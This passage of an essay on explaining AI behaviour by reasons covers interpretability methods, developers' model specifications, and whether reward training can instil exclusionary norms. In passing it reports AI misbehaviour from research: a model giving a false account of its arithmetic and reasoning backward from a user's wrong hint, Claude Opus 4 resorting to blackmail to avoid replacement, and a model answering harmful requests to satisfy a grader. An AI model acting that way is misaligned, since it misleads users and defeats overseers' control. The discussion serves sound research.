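The odds that she has not agreed rise from 1 to 7.39, and the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, so the strength is 1. The odds that the user wants a home address rise only to 2.72, which gives a strength of ½. One neuron can therefore support several propositions to different degrees. This fits real networks, where neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A negative strength means the neuron counts against the proposition. For a group of neurons, we add their vectors and do the same calculation.

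Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits. They trained it to more than 99% accuracy on test images and used 1,024 images as the situations. Reason strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. Each output neuron was a strong reason for its own digit and against the others.

They then intervened on the 128 neurons just before the output. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each activation *a* with *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is the neuron's average activation. This changed the network's answer every time for nine of the ten digits. Making the network give one particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. These changes are drastic, since a neuron with an average activation of 1 and a current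 activation of 2 would drop to −5. Doing the same to 20 random neurons would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

They also tried a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which correctly classified 91.2% of 500 film review excerpts as positive or negative. They used other reviews and a differently worded prompt to find the neurons most strongly associated with each sentiment. Changing ten neurons in the last layer then reversed 97.9% of the correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of the correct "negative" ones, so these neurons certainly affected the answer. But the last layer comes immediately before the model chooses a token, so a state there may represent the verdict the model is about to give rather than the qualities of the review that led to it. In that case, the state would not represent a reason for calling the review positive or negative.

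### Training for stronger reasons

Networks can also be trained to increase this strength. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a second LeNet with an added penalty that shrinks as each output neuron becomes a stronger reason for its own digit. It was as accurate as an ordinary LeNet (99.12% and 99.11%) but more resistant to noise designed to cause mistakes. With a moderate amount of this noise, it classified 78.6% of images correctly, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary network. With more noise, the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%.

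The first penalty may have made the network more robust through some effect other than improving its reasons, such as widening the gaps between the scores for right and wrong digits. Hornischer and Leitgeb also tried another penalty, based on how closely each output neuron's vector resembled an ideal reason for its digit. This made the interventions work even better, with success rates well above 90% for every digit except one, but it did not make the network more robust.

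They used a similar penalty to make a network fairer. The network predicted from census data whether people in Alabama earned more than a certain amount, and the penalty required its output to be equally strong evidence of a high income for men and women. Accuracy did not fall. With a threshold of $25,000, this measure of fairness improved. With a threshold of $50,000, the networks trained with and without the penalty both had perfect scores on it, but the one trained with the penalty did better on a standard measure that compares how often the two groups get a favourable prediction.

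### Is a neuron's reason the model's reason?

In the table of requests, the neuron's activation is evidence that the person has not agreed. The strength of this evidence does not depend on how the network uses the activation, because we calculated it only from how the neuron responded to the four requests. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a negative weight when computing the score for declining, the neuron makes a refusal less likely. If the weight is zero, the neuron makes no difference. We need the interventions to determine how a neuron affects the output.

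A thermometer would also satisfy Hornischer and Leitgeb's formula, since the height of its mercury supports the proposition that the water is hot. They say that having a reason for a proposition is an attitude towards it, but their formula does not test for that attitude.

The strengths also depend on choices that should not matter. Suppose we had tried only the first and last requests in the table. In those two requests, "the person has not agreed" is true exactly when "the user wants a home address" is true, so the two propositions are the same set of situations, and the neuron has a strength of 1.5 for each. We then could not distinguish a flat rule about addresses from a norm of privacy by looking inside the network either. The strengths also change with the scale of the activations. In many networks, we could double a neuron's activations and halve the weights that the next layer applies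 to them without changing any output, but the neuron's strengths would double from 1 and ½ to 2 and 1.

The method therefore seems most useful for finding candidates. It requires only ordinary runs of the network, and it can pick out a few neurons from thousands that may register consent. To show that one of them was part of the assistant's reason for declining, we would still need to intervene and check how its influence varies with the danger of sharing.

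### Logging what a model believes and wants

Explaining an output by reasons involves citing the system's beliefs and aims, which a list of active concepts doesn't supply. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even once we know the proposition, we need to know the system's attitude to it, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

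Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", an automatic record of a system's most important attitudes over time. A chess program's log might show the goal of winning, then a judgment, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. "Reason logging" would also link each attitude to any earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. In the flowers case, we would want links from "she has not agreed" and "protect her" to "decline". Such links would satisfy Davidson's demand for a cause, but they would also appear in the log of the "stalker" chain, so they would have to record how one attitude led to another to distinguish the two cases.

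He finds that current methods each supply only part of such a log:

- **Causal tracing** locates the activations that matter for a particular answer. Researchers garbled the words "The Eiffel Tower" inside a model so that it no longer said the tower was in Paris, then restored activations a few at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. By editing the layer they found, they could get the model to say "Rome", and even to advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But "Rome has a tower called" did not bring up the Eiffel Tower. The method also handles only one fact at a time.
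- **Probes** can read the state of a board from a network that plays the game Othello. When researchers changed activations that stood for a black piece to ones that stood for a white piece, the network's moves changed to suit. Training a probe requires knowing the truth about each case, which is easy for a board and hard for most things people talk about.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are networks that re-express activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, about 100 of them active at any time. When researchers amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. These features mostly correspond to concepts, and it is unclear how they combine into propositions.
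- **Chains of thought** already consist of sentences, but they leave things out and are often unfaithful.

These methods are of little help in identifying goals, because they were mostly designed to find beliefs or concepts. Chalmers thinks we could identify a goal partly by what the system does, given its beliefs. This again relies on behaviour as evidence, though with more information about the beliefs.

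Chalmers avoids a dispute about whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in this sense. Allowing such attitudes makes it easier to start logging them, but it doesn't answer Graff's doubts about whether a system has reasons. A log of generalized attitudes would be better evidence of reasons if it showed the attitudes combining in many ways, for instance if the same judgment about consent affected refusals, warnings and plans.

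There may also be no single correct log. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that if a system's attitudes are whatever best rationalises its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may rationalise them equally well. The log would then partly reflect the interpreter's choices. For example, one interpreter might log a probability of 0.1 that the user is a stalker, and another a probability of 0.5.

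Internal evidence could reduce this freedom. Suppose researchers find a state that tracks how likely a user is to be dangerous, and that the model relies on it when it writes warnings, summarises conversations and answers requests. If the state's value in the flowers case matches its value in other cases where the model assigns danger a probability of 0.1, the reconstruction that uses 0.5 seems much less plausible. The abstract is right that this assumes something about which internal state counts as the belief, but it is not arbitrary to choose a state that plays the same role in several unrelated tasks.

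### Tracing steps through a model

Researchers at Anthropic have come closer to tracing the reasons behind particular outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). They trained a replacement model that imitates part of the original using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how features affected one another and the output. They then removed the features that contributed little and grouped the remaining ones that had similar meanings. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested the graph by intervening on the original.

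The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed that it did so partly by working through Texas, rather than relying only on a memorised association. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model has an internal state that represents Texas and uses it appropriately, since "Sacramento" would be right if Dallas were in California. The graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so "because Dallas is in Texas" was only part of the explanation.

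**Addition.** Lindsey and colleagues found that the model followed two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other worked out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school.

Carrying the 1 is a correct way to show that the answer is 95, so the model justified its answer well, but its explanation of how it got there was false. It presumably learned to describe addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add by a separate route. The traced steps also form a reasonable argument, since 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the mechanism supports a different rational reconstruction from the one the model offered. This is evidence for Sarkar's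 view that models can't explain themselves, at least for answers they give without written working. If the model had written out the carrying step before answering, its description might have been true.

**A hinted answer.** In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and the user said she got 4. The model can't work out such a cosine in a single step. The graph showed that it worked backward from the user's 4. Since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The cosine is about 0.76 (in radians), so the right answer is 3. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the model also wrote 0.8, but this time it calculated that from the square root.

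The written working looks almost the same in the two cases, and editing it would probably not distinguish them. If we changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably answer 3 in both cases, because the final step depends on the number before it. The cases differ in where the 0.8 came from. The user who reads the working will think the model has checked her answer, but her answer was the model's reason for the step that seems to confirm it.

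Working backwards can be reasonable. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares the hinted calculation with the way the model writes rhymes. Given a line that ends in "grab it", the model activates features for "rabbit" before it begins the next line, and suppressing them at that point changes the likely last word. A poet aims to end on a rhyme, so choosing the ending first is sensible. Of the traced cases, this is about the closest to an action done for a goal. In the calculation, working backwards is a fault because the user takes the steps as evidence for the result.

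It is unclear how common such cases are. Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The replacement model also does not explain why attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, draws on some tokens and not others. They therefore present their cases as proof that these mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how often a model uses them. A researcher who found a path from "has not agreed" to "decline" in the flowers refusal would also need to ask how much of the refusal that path left unexplained.

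### Reasons a model is able to report

The addition case suggests that a model can report only some of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) try to find the part it can report. They start from a theory that a small set of representations in the brain becomes widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe her plan to go shopping but not the adjustments her brain is making to her posture.

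Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each result of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how activations affect the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. If slightly strengthening a pattern of activations makes the model more likely, on average, to later write "privacy", the pattern is "poised to verbalize" privacy, even in a conversation where the word never comes up. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. This commentary is by two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory.

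If this is right, a model's ability to report a reason truthfully depends partly on where the reason is represented. The two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 may lie outside the J-space, which would explain why it described the method taught in school instead. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by applying the lens to the same sum.

A model may be able to report a consideration that it did not act on. The lens averages over many contexts, and a pattern that usually leads the model to mention privacy may have no effect on a particular refusal. In the flowers case, the words "home address" could trigger the refusal while a representation of privacy in the J-space produces the remark that follows. The remark would then accurately report something the model represented, but not why it declined. A researcher could test this by suppressing that representation before the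 model begins its reply. If the assistant still declines but no longer mentions privacy, the representation explains the remark and not the refusal. If it gives out the address, the representation was probably part of why it declined, and she can then test whether it has less influence when the person has agreed.

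## What makes a norm authoritative in a trained model

A norm of privacy is authoritative for the assistant if it settles what the assistant does when other considerations weigh against it. Even if the assistant gave out the address once researchers had suppressed its representation of privacy, this would not show that the norm is authoritative, because little weighed against privacy in the flowers case. The assistant might have complied if the user had added that the recipient was dying or that the florist would close in ten minutes.

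Writing a norm into an official document, or rewarding outputs that conform to it during training, does not guarantee that the norm has this kind of authority over the model's choices. Suppose a developer's document forbids giving out a private person's address without her consent. The raters work quickly and reward every refusal that mentions an address, so training favours a flat rule against giving out addresses. But hardly anyone in the training conversations claims to be a courier, and the trained assistant gives an address to anyone who does, contrary to both the document's norm and the flat rule.

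### Norms in a developer's document

In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives an authority level to each of its policies and to each instruction a model receives. When these conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), policies at the "root" and "system" levels are hard rules, which users and developers cannot override. The rest are defaults. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as truthfulness, while hints in the conversation can also override a guideline-level default, such as tone of voice. A model should not help a user make a bomb, because a hard rule forbids it, but it should generally agree to roast a user who asks, because the policy against abuse is a default.

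OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it described reorganising the guidance around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares it with the previous version and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The explanation of the purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. As written, the spec therefore probably gives the highest level of authority to a norm against giving a stranger someone's home address.

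The update also moved the principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. This edit to the text does not by itself change any model's weights. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, written mainly for people, and usually aims to keep it no more than three months ahead of its models' behaviour. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. OpenAI says one cause of such gaps is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. An authority level therefore shows which norm the developer wants to prevail in a conflict, but does not establish that the model will follow that norm.

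Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives reasons for its norms. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's document, which consists of rules of action, with Anthropic's, which emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it presents its document's new organisation as a way to explain why a model should act as it does. Someone who knows only that addresses are private can't tell what to do about a photograph of a front door, but she can if she knows that the aim is to stop strangers from turning up uninvited. However, the reasons in such a document are the developer's normative reasons for adopting the norm. They become the model's motivating reasons only if training makes the model act on them.

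### Norms that training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, an optimization program makes outputs more likely the more reward they earn. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that "it maximized the reward" is an uninformative justification for a decision. In one of their examples, one person donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, and another because most doctors have brown eyes. A reward for donating would go to both.

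Reward may also fail to separate a norm from the habits that accompany it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, had a language model join two others discussing difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and otherwise replied "No response." In one version, the two also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". Newcomers copied these habits too, even when they lost points for it, and the better they followed the norm, the more they copied. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who copy an unnecessary action less when they have another explanation for it.

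The newcomers learned from the conversation without any change to their weights, so this is only indirect evidence about training. But a similar problem arises when a network learns from rewarded refusals. Besides protecting someone, those refusals may share a courteous tone and a remark about privacy, and the reward is a single number that doesn't distinguish among these features.

### Norms that exclude reasons

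Joseph Raz argued that some reasons concern other reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. In one of his examples, Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only by what is good for the boy. If Colin pays for a private school, he can't afford to give up his job and write the book he wants to write. The book is a reason against the school, and it may matter a great deal to him, but his promise excludes it. He leaves the book out of the decision rather than concluding that it matters less than the promise, and he still considers whether the boy would be happy at the school.

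*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email. A norm forbids the agent to disclose the private content of the messages it handles. Negotiations have stalled, and quoting a confidential message would get them moving. Under the norm, closing the deal is not a reason to quote the message. But the norm doesn't exclude considerations of safety, so forwarding a message may be right if it reveals a threat to someone's safety.

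Suppose that breaking the confidence counts 4 against disclosure. We can then compare an agent that weighs everything with one that leaves out the deal.

| Reasons for disclosing | Agent that weighs everything | Agent that excludes the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A deal worth 3 | 3 − 4 = −1, keeps quiet | 0 − 4 = −4, keeps quiet |
| A deal worth 10 | 10 − 4 = 6, discloses | 0 − 4 = −4, keeps quiet |
| A deal worth 1,000 | 1,000 − 4 = 996, discloses | 0 − 4 = −4, keeps quiet |
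| A deal worth 3 and a threat to someone's life, worth 50 | 3 + 50 − 4 = 49, discloses | 0 + 50 − 4 = 46, discloses |

The two agents disagree only about the larger deals, so someone who has seen an agent handle only small deals may attribute the wrong kind of norm to it. The same mistake is possible in the flowers case, where the earlier calculation compared the expected harm to the recipient with the benefit of the flowers arriving. If the assistant's privacy norm excludes that benefit as a reason for sharing the address, the comparison is the wrong reconstruction of the assistant's reasoning, even when it gives the right answer.

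OpenAI's Model Spec appears to contain both norms that exclude competing considerations and norms that are weighed against them. A user can't override a hard rule, no matter how much she would gain, which resembles exclusion. For side effects, the Model Spec lists considerations that the model should balance, such as avoiding irreversible actions and finishing the task quickly.

A user can also ask a model to exclude some of her own reasons. In a case that thezvi discusses, she tells it not to let her order sweets on impulse and later writes "order me a lava cake". Her craving is a reason to order the cake, but her earlier instruction was meant to stop the model from counting such cravings. Under the current Spec, the model should check with her first. If she says she wants the cake despite her earlier instruction, the model should order it, because a later instruction replaces an earlier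 one of the same authority. She can lift the exclusion whenever she likes, but thezvi would prefer to let users bind themselves more firmly.

### The argument that reward can only set a price

Baum and colleagues argue that training by reward can't instil a norm that excludes anything. In outline, their argument is this:

1. Alignment training affects a model's norms only through the rewards it gives for behaviour.
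2. A reward can discourage a type of action only by attaching a cost to it. It cannot remove the action from the options that an agent weighs.
3. An agent that pursues goals chooses among its options by weighing their gains against their costs.
4. So an agent trained in this way breaks a norm whenever the gain from doing so exceeds the cost.

They compare such a norm to a speed limit enforced by a camera. The fine is a price that a driver in enough of a hurry may decide to pay.

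Suppose that in training the email agent gets 10 points for closing a deal and loses 4 for disclosing a private message. If it closes a stalled deal by disclosing a message, it gets 10 − 4 = 6 points. If it keeps the message private and the deal stays stalled, it gets 0. Training therefore makes disclosure more likely despite the penalty. A developer can raise the penalty to 20, but a deal worth 30 would still outweigh it. No finite penalty has the same effect as leaving the deal out of the calculation. If training detects only half of the disclosures, the expected penalty for each also falls, from 4 to 2.

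Baum and colleagues think that reward also fails to convey how general a norm is. The norm of confidentiality forbids a type of conduct, which includes quoting and paraphrasing as well as forwarding, whereas penalties apply to particular outputs. An agent penalized only for forwarding emails may learn to stop forwarding them but still paraphrase them.

One might try to build exclusion into the training method. In Safe RLHF, a method that Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2024, harmlessness is a constraint, separate from the helpfulness score. But the method enforces the constraint with a multiplier, which rises while the model is too harmful on average and falls once it is within the limit. Baum and colleagues point out that this multiplier still sets how much helpfulness can make up for a given harm. Another approach is to rank outputs by confidentiality first and use the value of the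 deal only to break ties. Baum and colleagues concede that no deal could then outweigh the norm, but object that the ranking is the same in every context, whereas a real norm gives way to some considerations and not to others. If we ranked safety above confidentiality to allow for threats, a trivial gain in safety would justify revealing anything. They add that practical methods enforce the ranking only within a tolerance.

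Some norms can be weighed against other reasons instead of excluding them. Baum and colleagues accept that speed limits may work this way, and that a driverless car should trade small risks against progress as human drivers do. They claim only that such weighing is wrong for certain norms, typically ones that protect particular people from being used for someone else's ends. An agent that quotes a confidential message to close a deal uses the message's author in this way.

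### Reading a rule and being governed by it

Developers also state norms in words and give them to the model to read. This seems to bypass reward, since editing the text can change what a model does without retraining. Baum and colleagues reply that the text is only another input, and that how the model responds to it depends on weights that rewards have shaped.

A policy is whatever determines what a system does in each situation. An obedient policy treats the specification as authoritative, while a calculating policy has learned that following the specification is usually advantageous and follows it only when it is. If following it was advantageous throughout training, both policies gave the same outputs and earned the same rewards, so they left the same training record. The model's written reasoning about the specification may not distinguish them either, because training may reward the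 model for reasoning in the approved way.

This is Quine's problem again, since both policies fit the record but only one amounts to being guided by the specification. Pretraining also shapes how a model responds to a specification, so Baum and colleagues go too far when they say that scored behaviour alone does. Before any training on reward, a network has learned from stories, court judgments and staff handbooks how people treat rules they accept. Reward may then strengthen an existing disposition to take instructions seriously. This weakens the premise that norms reach the model only through reward, though it doesn't show which policy a given model has.

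### Does a trained network weigh rewards?

The premise that the agent weighs gains against costs is also open to doubt. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a network trained by reward need not want reward or even represent it. When an output earns reward, the optimizer adjusts the weights to make the computation that produced it more likely to recur. An agent that kept a confidence may have estimated the penalty for breaking it, or it may have recognised a private message and moved on to something else. Either way, the reward strengthens the computation the agent used.

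A driver who has paid many speeding fines may end up keeping to the limit out of habit, without thinking about fines, even on a road without cameras. Similarly, even if training penalized disclosure, the trained network may not represent a penalty and weigh it against the value of the deal.

Baum and colleagues reply that their claim is about what the training objective encodes and selects for, not what the network contains. They also restrict it to agents, which they define as choosing actions as means to ends. But they accept that a person can pursue her ends using only permitted means, so choosing means to ends doesn't require weighing everything. To conclude that a trained agent will break its norms when the gain is large enough, they must also claim that the agent weighs its norms against the gain, which is a claim about what the network contains.

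There is evidence that a model can treat a norm roughly as something to weigh against reward, at least after training that rewards cheating. Baum and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues on a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests and was then trained on tasks it could cheat at. Before this second training, it answered only 0.7% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it answered 29% when a visible grader rewarded answering. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that it should refuse but gave priority to satisfying the grader. The result doesn't show that all training by reward has this effect.

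Turner's point doesn't establish that networks exclude reasons either, because failing to weigh a consideration is different from excluding it. A filter that blocks every email marked "private" never weighs the value of a deal, but only because deals don't affect anything it does. Colin excludes his book from one decision but still considers it in others. To exclude the deal in the same way, the email agent would have to treat it as a reason elsewhere, for instance by offering a larger discount or replying faster when more money is at stake, but not let the money affect whether it quotes a private message.

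### Training on documents that explain a norm

Developers can also train a model on text about its norms, such as a constitution or stories about an AI that follows them. Suppose the text includes the sentence "The value of a deal is no reason to break a confidence." This sentence directly excludes the deal's value as a reason for disclosure. Training adjusts the weights to make those words more probable in that context, without assigning disclosure a penalty that a valuable enough deal could outweigh.

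Baum and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that their claim about prices does not apply to supervised training on demonstrations or on documents that explain norms. They maintain only that such data, like rewards, do not determine what the model does when nobody would notice a violation. This is a large concession, because they claim in their paper's subtitle that alignment training "cannot instill norms", and at least one developer now trains its models partly on such documents.

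In simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way for a model to reach its goal or avoid replacement, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic later trained models on documents based on its constitution and on fiction about ethical AI, and these models reportedly never blackmailed anyone in the same test. Baum and colleagues argue that the test shows only how the models behave where a violation would be noticed.

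That is a fair reply about unobserved behaviour, but it doesn't address their other claim, that a large enough gain outweighs a penalty even when the violation is certain to be noticed. In the test, the earlier model's reasons for blackmail were strong enough that it attempted it almost every time, while the later models refrained in the same situation. This is some evidence that the new training did more than attach the old penalty to blackmail. But it could have attached a much larger penalty, or removed the motive by making the models care less about being replaced.

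A network can also learn to write about a norm without being governed by it. It learns to predict confessions of fraud as well as codes of ethics, and training on a constitution makes it better at predicting constitutions. On the theory of Leibo and colleagues, that training could also lead the model to follow the constitution, if the model continues in the role of the character the constitution describes. If that character would never treat money as a reason to betray a client, a model that continued the role accurately wouldn't either. But most developers also train by reward. If that training then rewarded the agent more for deals it closed by disclosing messages, it would push the model towards a different character.

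### Exclusion that nobody selected for

Training by reward might also produce exclusion by accident. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, use an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain how a process can select something without selecting for it. A sieve lets only small balls through. If the small balls all happen to be green, only green balls come through, but the sieve has selected them for their size, not their colour.

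Suppose that every deal in training is worth between 1 and 50, and that every disclosure is detected and penalized by 100. An agent that subtracts 100 from the deal's value and an agent that excludes the deal's value from consideration will both always keep quiet, so they earn the same reward. Training has selected for keeping quiet, and exclusion may have come through with it, as the green balls did.

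Baum and colleagues accept that something like a constraint might emerge in the network, but they argue that nothing in the objective selects for it and that no behavioural evidence can show that it has emerged. They also think that reward often favours violating such a constraint. When the agent can close a deal only by an unnoticed disclosure, an agent that always keeps confidences gets no reward, while one that breaks them when nobody would notice gets the full reward. The strength of this incentive depends on how heavily training rewards finished tasks and how often such cases arise, which they leave as an empirical question.

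This is a good reason not to count on exclusion, but it doesn't show that exclusion is absent. An explanation of an output depends on what the network does now, and a norm that arose by accident can govern that as well as one that training selected for. If the agent does exclude the deal, then "it kept quiet because the message was private, and the deal was no reason to share it" is a true explanation. The accidental origin matters more for how long the explanation will stay true, because further training doesn't tend to preserve what it doesn't reward.

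It is less clear what exclusion would amount to inside a network. Many networks contain units that replace negative numbers with zero. Let *v* be the value of the deal, and let *c* be 1 if the message is private and 0 if it is not. Such a unit could pass on the value of the deal as

contribution to disclosing = max(0, *v* − 100*c*).

When the message isn't private, a deal worth 10 contributes 10. When it is private, a deal worth 10 or 50 contributes nothing, as exclusion requires, but a deal worth 150 contributes 50. The norm excludes deals worth up to 100 and subtracts 100 from larger ones. If the network can't represent a value above 100, the exclusion is complete. So the distinction between excluding a reason and weighing heavily against it, which is sharp in Raz's theory, may depend in a network on the range of values it can represent.

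Even a lawyer who has kept every confidence for thirty years might sell one for ten million pounds. The sale would not show that she had been weighing her clients' secrets against money all along, because she may regard it as a betrayal. An agent that only weighs confidentiality against other goals has no reason to regret a disclosure that gained more than it lost. An apology would be weak evidence of regret, since language models apologise readily. A warning to the person whose message the agent had quoted would be stronger evidence, if giving it put the deal at risk.

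## Finding out which norm training instilled

If an email agent has kept private messages private in every negotiation, and no deal was worth more than 50, its record fits a norm that excludes the deal's value as a reason to disclose them. It also fits a norm that only treats disclosure as a drawback to weigh against that value. A third norm, which nobody would think of stating, fits too: protect private messages when a deal is worth less than 57, and disclose them otherwise. Watching the agent handle more small deals would not show which norm it has.

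### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem for arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5 otherwise.

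If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. The idea that you meant quus is absurd, but it fits every sum you have ever done. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, because you have only ever counted finitely many heaps. So you can't answer him by saying that you learned a general method, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. He accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus.

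Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. The training text takes the place of your past sums. Because it is finite, infinitely many rules fit it but differ on cases it doesn't contain.

Kripke considered whether a machine could settle the matter by embodying the right function. If a pocket calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, we call it faulty because we assume that someone built it to add. If someone had built it to compute quus, 5 would be the correct answer. Real machines also wear out and run out of digits, so we can't say that a machine's function is just whatever it does. Kripke concluded that what counts as a malfunction depends on which program we take the machine to embody, and that for an ordinary machine the designer's intentions determine this.

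Nobody wrote the program that a trained network runs. An assistant that gives private addresses to anyone who claims to be a courier may be misapplying a privacy norm, or correctly applying a norm with an exception for couriers. Giving out the address is a malfunction relative to what the developer intended, but the developer's intentions don't establish which norm explains what the assistant did.

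### Three replies tried on a network

Some philosophers reply that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125. We can test a network's dispositions much more thoroughly than a person's, since we can freeze its weights and run it on any input it can take. Barman and colleagues ran tests like this on models they had trained to add. They trained one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76% of sums in that range right, but none with 21 or 22 digits. When they gave it extra information about which digits line up, it got 92% right within the training range, 73% with 21 or 22 digits and 34% with 23 or 24.

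It is hard to say which function the second version was disposed to compute. Taken literally, the function agrees with addition about a third of the time at 23 or 24 digits. We would rather say that the model was adding and made mistakes, but that already uses addition to sort its outputs into right and wrong. Kripke made the same objection about people, who are also disposed to make mistakes. We can use a network's dispositions to predict what it will do with a new request, which is much of what a user wants to know, but not to determine which of its outputs are errors.

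Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus, whose definition needs the extra numbers 57 and 5. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. This answer is less troubling for a network, because there is a fact about what it will output for 68 + 57, and simplicity could be evidence about that. But a rule we find simple may not be simple for the network.

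The standard example is a small network from 2023, which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on something like a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It first memorised these and failed on the others, but much later in training it began to get nearly all of the others right too. The training penalised large weights, and this pressure towards simplicity helped to produce the rule by favouring a general method over a memorised list.

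The general method was not one that people would call simple, though. Nanda and colleagues worked it out by inspecting the weights, which is the remaining reply to Kripke. The network treated each number as an angle, added the angles, and gave each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(angle of the sum − angle of *c*).

On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores cos 0° = 1, while 3 scores cos 30° = 0.87 and 8 scores −1. With 113 hours, neighbouring answers would get almost equal scores at a single rotation speed. The network therefore used several speeds at once and added up the scores, since only the right answer scores highly at every speed.

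This is good evidence that the trained network did not look up its answers in a list. A network that computed something like quus would need some part that responds differently to numbers of 57 and above, and a researcher could search for it. Inspection can also distinguish methods that give the same answers. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design learned to do the same sums by a different procedure. The sceptic can doubt little here in any case, since anyone can check all 12,769 sums.

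Inspection is less decisive when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Barman and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to add and then tried to read digits from its activations. After ordinary training, they could read the last digit of each number with an accuracy of 87% or more, but the last digit of the sum with an accuracy of only 12.7%, little better than guessing. Training that gave the model more information about the numbers raised the accuracy for the sum's last digit to 84.8%. But this model, which had trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got only 27% of sums right at 16 or 17 digits and 0.1% at 18 or 19. It had not learned to add, even though the last digit of the sum could usually be read from its activations.

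Kripke's solution was that a person's answer is correct if it survives correction by her community. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) similarly traces the norms of language to people's need to coordinate, since we can communicate only if we use words consistently. These accounts may explain why 125 is the right answer. But as Barman and colleagues point out, a community can agree on the right answer without knowing how a network reaches it.

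### An evaluation based on Kripke's challenge

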